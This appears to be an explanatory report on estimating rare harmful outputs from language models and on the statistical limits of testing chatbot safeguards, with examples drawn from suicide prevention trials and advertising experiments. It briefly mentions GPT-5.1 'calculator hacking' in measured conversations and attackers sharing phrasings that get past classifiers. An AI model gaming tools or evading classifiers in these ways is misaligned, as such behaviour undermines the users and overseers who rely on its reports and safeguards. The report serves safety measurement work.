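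Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95 per cent of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, even though they predated the model by more than a year. The estimates were worst for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting.

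Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies using 10,000 WildChat prompts. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that invents long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also matters in dangerous situations, or because Petri's overall scores depend largely on common faults such as overconfidence.

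It is also much easier to agree on which models are better than to measure a small change. With one reply to each of 100,000 openings, an outsider could reliably detect that a harm's rate had halved only for harms that occur at least 47 times per 100,000 turns. At GPT-5.4's real rates, 6 of the 20 tracked categories are that common.

### Importance sampling from a less safe model

Even a risky opening may produce a harmful reply only once in 10,000 attempts, so a single attempt can give a false impression of safety. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a test of 313 harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

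Importance sampling, described earlier as a way to choose turns for labelling, can also estimate such probabilities with far fewer samples. The developer makes a less safe variant of the model, collects its replies and gives each harmful one a weight:

weight = probability of the reply under the original model / probability under the variant

The estimate is the sum of the harmful replies' weights divided by the total number of replies. Suppose the variant gives a harmful reply 10 per cent of the time and the original 0.01 per cent. If every harmful reply is a thousand times as likely under the variant, each has a weight of 0.001. In 500 replies, the developer should expect 50 harmful ones, which give an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13 per cent of the estimate. Getting the same precision by sampling the original model directly would take more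 than half a million replies.

In practice, the reduction in samples is smaller because the weights are unequal, and a few heavily weighted replies can dominate the estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks* created the variants by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

For even rarer outputs, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains the variant by adjusting the model's weights. The paper tests more than 300 artificial events, such as the appearance of particular words, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million in GPT-2, a small early model, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or about 16-fold, with 128 samples per estimate. An error that large would turn a true probability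 of 1 in 100 million into an estimate of about 1 in 6 million or 1 in 1.6 billion. Such an estimate could help a developer decide whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to tolerate, but it could not show that a safeguard had reduced the failure's probability by a tenth.

Importance sampling can also fail badly if the variant misbehaves in different ways from the original. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. It pauses each reply at several points, makes extra copies of the unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards harm, and drops some of the others. Adjusting the weights of the copies keeps the estimate unbiased.

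They compared this with the method from *Estimating Tail Risks* on three kinds of harmful request, using 1,024 samples for each estimate and averaging over five runs. The older method's errors were 31, 44 and 129 per cent, and theirs were 14, 16 and 26 per cent. The reference rates came from 10,000 direct samples. These gave only about 25 harmful replies for the rarest harm, requests about illegal goods, so that reference rate has a standard error of about 20 per cent.

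Their method is also more accurate when the definition of harm changes. In a story-writing test, they broadened the definition until the harm was more than six times as common, then reused the old samples. The older method's error rose from 3 to 58 per cent, because its variant had learned to produce only the original kind of harm. The new method's stayed below 15 per cent.

### Extrapolating to ask whether fine-tuning worked

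*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) addresses a problem common to most training-based safeguards. If the model rarely failed before the training and fails even less afterwards, a test of a few thousand replies may find no failures in either version.

Their method, ALE, reverses and exaggerates the effect of the training. At each step in a reply, it compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to every possible next token and combines them as follows:

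log probability = log p_old + α × (log p_old − log p_new) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the new model and 0 gives the old one. Positive values move further from the new model, and failures become common enough to count. Over part of this range, the logarithm of the failure rate is nearly linear in α, and the researchers extend that line back to the old and new models.

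ALE finds a suitable value of α without any labels, then labels 1,024 replies at that value. The share that fail gives the height of the line. Its slope, s, is the average rate at which the failing replies' log probabilities change with α. In one test the researchers trained the open model Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes in a way that leaks no information through timing. At α = 4.5, 124 of the 1,024 replies failed, or 12 per cent. If the slope were 1.5, the estimated rates would be:

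old model: 0.12 × e^(−4.5 × 1.5) = about 14 per 100,000

new model: 0.12 × e^(−5.5 × 1.5) = about 3 per 100,000

ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts in 37 of 41 comparisons, which covered failure rates down to a few per 100,000.

To tell whether training made failures rarer, the developer needs the ratio of the two rates, which is e^s. An error of 0.1 in the slope s would change the new model's estimated rate by a factor of about 1.7, because the line extends over 5.5 steps. It would change the ratio by only about 10 per cent, because the two models are one step apart. But the ratio would still be wrong if the line bends before it reaches the two models.

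In five coding tasks, the researchers counted failures directly at earlier and later stages of training in secure programming, and the failure rate fell between 13-fold and about 150-fold. ALE's estimate of the fall was within a factor of two in four tasks and nearly four times too large in the fifth. ALE would therefore have shown that these improvements were large, but errors of this size would hide a 10 per cent improvement.

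ALE also can't show that training made failures more common. It gives an estimate only when the slope is positive, so every estimate implies that failures became rarer. The developer needs other evidence to determine whether training made them rarer or more common.

The kind of failure also matters. In one task, Reichherzer and colleagues trained the model to open files with a function that can't run hidden code. At the last stage they measured, they found 8 failures in 100,000 direct samples, about eight times as many as ALE had estimated. All 8 used the safe function but failed the test because they mishandled an error. Training had apparently removed most of the dangerous mistakes, and the remaining failures came from a different mistake that the exaggerated model rarely made. Importance sampling from the same replies gave an estimate about 24 times too low.

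### Forecasting the riskiest request

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst case will be among millions of untested requests. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes a way to extrapolate this from a few hundred or a few thousand test requests. The researchers estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each one. They find that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of requests.

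Suppose the riskiest of 900 requests produces harm 1 time in 10,000, and the riskiest of 9,000 does so 1 time in 1,000. The tenfold increase in requests has multiplied the base-10 logarithm of the probability by 0.75, from −4 to −3. If another tenfold increase does the same, the logarithm would reach −2.25, so the riskiest of 90,000 requests should produce harm about once in 180 attempts.

In tests about dangerous information, Anthropic used about 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A safeguard that halved the risk of every request would change the true risk by only a factor of two, so a developer who compared forecasts made before and after adding it could easily miss the improvement.

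## Effects that no available sample can reveal

Replay can supply more unsafe replies to count, but it cannot show whether people come to harm. Suppose a developer wants to test whether a safeguard prevents suicides in a population with 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the world average. The formula for rare events gives the sample needed to detect a 1 per cent fall as about 156,000 deaths in the control arm, or about 1.6 billion person-years in each arm. An experiment that enrolled all of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users would take about three and a half years to detect this effect, which would save about 900 lives a year if every user had the safeguard.

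The company doesn't observe these deaths either. Fortune (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that about 1,500 users die by suicide each week. He assumed that 10 per cent of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week used ChatGPT. If a new safeguard prevented a tenth of the deaths among users, the worldwide total, and so any estimate made this way, would fall by only 1 per cent.

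The company cannot tell a user who has died from one who has lost interest. It could try to match accounts with death records, but those are incomplete. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Reducing Suicide* (2002), studies suggest that official figures understate the true suicide rate by about 30 per cent. If the records missed the same share of suicides in both arms, the estimated percentage fall would not be biased, but the experiment would need about 1.4 times as many people as it would with complete records.

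Studying only people at high risk greatly reduces the sample needed. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022) reports a trial of 18,644 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts, of whom 45 died by suicide within 18 months, or about 160 per 100,000 a year. If the 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal thinking in a given week had the same death rate, and a safeguard prevented a tenth of their deaths, suicides among all users would fall by only 0.24 per cent. Detecting that fall would take 27 billion person-years per arm, while a trial of the high-risk users alone would need about 930,000. That many high-risk users may exist, but the trial would be more than 60 times as large as the outpatient trial.

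Almost all clinical trials have been too small to detect changes in suicide rates, according to *Looking to the Future*, a review of suicide research. In a 2026 review, *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, only one study reported the number of suicide deaths, which was zero in both arms. Researchers therefore often measure suicidal thoughts instead, but the Institute of Medicine considers it unclear whether these strongly predict suicide.

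### Catastrophic misuse

For the worst kinds of misuse, the expected number of events during any experiment is below one. Suppose that without safeguards somebody would use a chatbot to carry out a mass-casualty attack once every 20 years on average, and that a classifier halves this rate. The chance of a year without an attack then rises from 95.1 to 97.5 per cent. Such a year is only 1.025 times as likely with a working classifier as with one that does nothing, so it provides almost no evidence that the classifier works. Reaching a likelihood ratio of eight, the proposed standard for moderately strong evidence, would take about 83 years without an attack.

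An attack would not settle the question either, because an attack in a given year would be only about twice as likely if the classifier were useless as if it worked. The developer can use the methods for very rare outputs to estimate how often a model would give dangerous instructions, but not how often somebody would obtain the materials, follow the instructions and succeed.

### Twenty-five advertising experiments

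Online advertisers face a milder, well-documented version of this problem. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 randomised experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online adverts. The median campaign reached over a million people, and the researchers could link the adverts to individual purchases or new accounts.

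In a typical retail advertising campaign, people spent an average of $7 each, with a standard deviation of $75. An advert that cost 14 cents per person had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25 per cent return. The median confidence interval for the return was about 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that seemed to break even might have lost half its cost or made a 50 per cent profit. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, the version Lewis and Rao published in 2015, gives the median width as over 100 points.

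Ten of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect on sales. Only three could distinguish a 50 per cent return from breaking even, and none could distinguish a 10 per cent return from breaking even. To make that last distinction, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger, and the median experiment at the financial firms, which counted new accounts, 1,241 times larger.

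Rare harms are noisier still. The standard deviation of retail sales was about 10 times the mean, but for an outcome that affects 1 person in 10,000, it is 100 times the mean. The required sample grows with the square of this ratio, so detecting the same percentage change in the rare outcome takes 100 times as many people.

Comparing people without random assignment would make small effects even harder to measure. Lewis and Rao consider an advert that breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the people who saw it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't see it, that existing difference would be 600 times the advert's effect. People who see a crisis message also differ from other users in ways that could easily outweigh the message's effect.

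### What happens when teams test anyway

A team that runs a very small experiment will occasionally get a significant result, but the estimated size of the effect will usually be wrong. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two such errors. A Type S error is a significant estimate with the wrong sign, which makes a helpful safeguard appear harmful. A Type M error is one with the wrong magnitude, and it is measured by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

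With 80 per cent power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Power falls to 10 per cent when the true effect is 0.65 standard errors. This would happen in an experiment with a million turns in each arm and a base rate of 5 unsafe replies per 100,000 turns, if the safeguard prevented an eighth of those replies. The developer should expect 50 unsafe replies in the control arm and about 44 in the treatment arm, and the standard error of the difference would be 9.7.

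A difference must be at least 19 events to be significant, and that is three times the true effect. If a thousand teams ran this experiment, about 94 would find a significant benefit and about 5 would find significant harm. The significant estimates would average a change of about 23 events, or 47 per cent, although the safeguard prevents only 12.5 per cent of events. If a safeguard prevented 1 per cent, every significant result would exaggerate the effect at least 39-fold, and about 44 per cent of them would have the wrong sign.

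Lakens (2025) questions whether these calculations are useful in practice. He quotes a later remark by Gelman that their value is "rhetorical", although the 2014 paper recommends them before and after data collection. The calculations also require the developer to assume the size of the true effect, which is what the experiment was meant to find. But a rough assumption can be enough. If safeguards of a certain kind have never reduced a harm by more than a fifth, a 47 per cent fall in a small experiment is probably an overestimate.

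Teams may also have reasons to prefer noisy tests. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) models a company in which product teams choose what to test and another group sets the rules for launching it. If the company rewards each team for the measured improvement from its launches, a team gains by running many small tests. A team that splits its traffic among four useless safeguards instead of testing one has four times as many chances of a false success, and each false success looks twice as large because the standard error doubles. On average, the team gets eight times as much credit for safeguards that have no effect.

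Kessler proves that the incentive disappears if the company instead discounts each estimate according to its noise. In 2024 the owner of one part of Amazon's service adopted such a rule. Kessler compared five-month periods before and after the change and found about 15 per cent fewer tests and standard errors over 30 per cent smaller. The ratio of true effects to noise more than doubled, though this increase was statistically significant for only one of the two metrics. Kessler estimates that testing became about 60 per cent more valuable, even though launches fell by more than half.

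The launch criteria changed at the same time as the scoring rule, so the data can't isolate the rule's effect. In another part of Amazon that kept the old scoring, the number of tests rose while their precision hardly changed. This makes a company-wide trend a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a local cause such as a reorganisation. A safety team that has to report a measured benefit every quarter would face the same temptation.

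### Failures that more users cannot cure

So far, the obstacle has been chance, which a large enough sample would overcome. Random assignment also relies on the assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcomes. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and a larger sample can't fix it.

Attackers can cause interference by moving between accounts. Suppose 200 people try to misuse a model, 100 from accounts in each arm, and the safeguard stops half of the attempts it sees. The 50 people it stops each try again from a control-arm account and succeed. The treatment arm then has 50 successes and the control arm has 150, so the safeguard appears to cut successful misuse by two-thirds, although all 200 people succeeded. If every account had the safeguard, half of the second attempts would also fail and 150 of the 200 people would succeed, a true reduction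 of 25 per cent.

Interference can also hide a benefit. Suppose a safeguard halves the number of scams that people in the treatment arm write, and the developer measures how many users in each arm lose money to scammers. Scammers in each arm may target users in either arm, so losses would fall by a quarter in both arms and the experiment would find no difference.

The developer can reduce interference by assigning whole groups to an arm, such as all accounts that share a payment card or all users in a country. This leaves fewer independent units. Grouping by payment card also fails against attackers who use a different card for each account.

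Behaviour can also change after an experiment ends. Attackers share phrasings that get past a classifier, and users learn to ignore warnings, as some did with Twitter's prompt. A two-week test of a billion people can estimate the effect precisely, but only for those two weeks. To find out whether the effect lasts six months, the developer has to keep a control group for six months.

### Partial remedies and their costs

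Testing several safeguards as one bundle makes the effect larger. Ten safeguards that each prevent 1 per cent of a harm would together prevent about 9.6 per cent. Detecting that takes about 1,600 control-arm events, compared with 156,000 for one safeguard alone. *Optimizing Suicide Prevention Programs and Their Implementation in Europe (OSPI Europe)* describes a study that tests five kinds of suicide prevention together. The study also pools four regions and counts non-fatal suicidal acts along with deaths to gain power.

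Testing safeguards as a bundle can hide a harmful one. If nine safeguards each prevented 2 per cent of the harm and a tenth increased it by 5 per cent, the bundle would still reduce harm by about 12 per cent. Removing the tenth would raise the reduction to about 17 per cent, but a test of the whole bundle would not show that. Combining outcomes can mislead in a similar way, because a programme could reduce non-fatal acts without reducing deaths.

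A long-running holdback can show whether an effect fades. If nearly everyone else has the safeguard, the held-back group needs about 16 million graded turns to detect a 10 per cent fall from a base rate of 5 per 100,000. But the company has to maintain the old version and give both groups all other updates. Otherwise the experiment gradually becomes a comparison between an old product and a new one.

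Shrinkage corrects exaggerated estimates by pulling them towards the average of past experiments. In the form that Kessler describes, it uses this formula:

shrunken estimate = past average + w × (new estimate − past average)

w = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + squared standard error)

Suppose earlier safeguards prevented 5 per cent of the harm on average, and their true effects had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A new experiment estimates a 47 per cent fall with a standard error of 19 points. The weight on the new estimate, w, is 25/(25 + 361), or 0.065, so the shrunken estimate is a fall of about 8 per cent. If the standard error had been 5 points, w would be 0.5 and the shrunken estimate would be 26 per cent.

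Shrinkage gives a more believable number but very little new information, since the remaining uncertainty is nearly as large as it was before the experiment. It also underrates a safeguard that really is much better than its predecessors, and it depends on a reliable record of past effects. Amazon had calculated shrunken estimates for years, but until 2024 they were almost the same as the raw ones because its figure for the variance of true effects was implausibly large.

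When an experiment finds no significant effect, the developer can still report how large a benefit or harm it rules out. For example, the outpatient trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, explains that health systems were unlikely to adopt an outreach programme unless it cut the risk of a suicide attempt from about 4 to 3 per cent. The researchers therefore planned to enrol 19,500 people, enough to detect a 25 per cent fall. The result for one programme, care management, was not significant, but the interval ran from a 16 per cent fall in self-harm to a 37 per cent rise, which excluded the 25 per cent fall that would have justified the programme.

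### Whether to withhold a safeguard

All of these designs except a comparison of two safeguards leave some people without protection for a time. The objection is that a company that believes a safeguard helps people in crisis should give it to all of them, particularly since users in an online experiment may not know they are in one.

The cost of withholding can be calculated. If a safeguard prevents a share d of the harm, a small holdback needs about 7.85/d² events for 80 per cent power, and the safeguard would have prevented a share d of these. The number of preventable events is therefore:

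preventable events in the holdback = 7.85 / d

This is about 16 events for a safeguard that prevents half of the harm, 79 for one that prevents a tenth, and 785 for one that prevents a hundredth. A company might accept 79 more unsafe replies to learn whether a safeguard works, but it could not defend 79 more deaths.

Safeguards should be tested because even a sensible one can do harm. The second programme in the outpatient trial taught four coping skills online, including mindfulness and paced breathing. People who were offered it had a 29 per cent higher risk of self-harm than those who received usual care (97.5 per cent interval 2 to 64 per cent). Without a control group, a health system could have offered the programme to everyone and never discovered the harm.

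Excluding vulnerable people from trials can also hide a treatment's benefit. The Institute of Medicine cites a 1997 review of 13 outpatient trials with suicidal participants. Six of the seven trials that included people at high risk found significant effects, but none of the six that excluded them did. The trials tested different treatments, so this doesn't prove that the exclusions caused the null results, but a benefit is harder to detect in low-risk participants because they have fewer events.

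Suicide prevention trials rarely stop because they endanger participants. The University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus describes a review of 1,205 studies, none of which stopped because of safety problems that arose within the study. This is reassuring about trials with medical oversight, but less so about chatbot experiments, where there may be nobody checking on participants and a trial can do harm without anyone stopping it.

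A company can reduce the conflict by comparing two versions of a safeguard, so that everyone gets one, though this can't show whether either is better than none. It can also use a staggered rollout, as in the protocol for a Dutch province, *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)*. The researchers calculated that they could detect a 20 per cent fall only if there were at least 184 suicides a year, and the province had 365 in 2017. A chatbot company that used this design would leave some users without the safeguard during the rollout and have no control group once it ended.

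The Institute of Medicine describes a third option, risk-based allocation, in which everyone above a certain risk score gets the new treatment and everyone below it gets the usual one. Researchers model how outcomes depend on the score in the lower-risk group, then use the model to predict how the higher-risk group would have fared without the new treatment. This protects the people in greatest danger, but it assumes that the relationship between score and outcome is the same at every level of risk. If danger rises faster at high scores than the model predicts, a useful safeguard can look harmful. The estimate is also less precise than one from a randomised trial of the same size.

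Withholding a safeguard from a comparison group is easiest to defend when the safeguard could plausibly backfire, the group is small, and the measured outcome is a bad reply rather than an injury. It is hardest to defend when the safeguard is a simple repair, such as correcting a wrong helpline number.

### Deciding without a measurable effect

A developer still has to decide whether to launch a safeguard whose effect it can't detect. It can compare the cost with the expected benefit:

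expected benefit = number of harms without the safeguard × expected fall × value of preventing one harm

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 10,000 die by suicide each year. A safeguard costs $20 million a year, including the inconvenience to users, and the company values preventing a death at $10 million. The safeguard is worthwhile if it prevents more than two deaths a year, a fall of 0.02 per cent. Detecting a fall that small would take about 390 million deaths in the control arm, so a company that required a significant result would never launch the safeguard.

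The expected fall in suicides has to account for the chance that the safeguard does harm. If the developer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the safeguard reduces suicides by 0.1 per cent, a 30 per cent chance that it does nothing and a 10 per cent chance that it increases them by 0.2 per cent, the expected fall is 0.04 per cent. That is four deaths a year, which is enough to justify the safeguard's cost. If the chances are instead 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the expected fall is one death a year, which is too few to justify it.

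Severity can justify action against very unlikely events. If an attack that kills 10,000 people would otherwise occur once every 20 years, a classifier that makes it 10 per cent less likely prevents an average of 50 deaths a year. If the attack would occur once every 2,000 years, the classifier prevents an average of one death every two years. The developer cannot determine by experiment which rate is closer to the truth, so it should check whether its decision changes across the plausible range. A classifier that refuses very few harmless requests may be worthwhile at either rate, while one that refuses many may be worthwhile only at the higher rate.

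In the suicide example, the decision depends on whether the chance of backfiring is 10 or 20 per cent. The developer can learn something about that chance from behaviour common enough to measure. For instance, if it fears that a crisis message makes people feel dismissed, it can count how many leave the conversation right after it. Detecting a rise in that share from 20 to 22 per cent takes only about 6,500 conversations in each arm.
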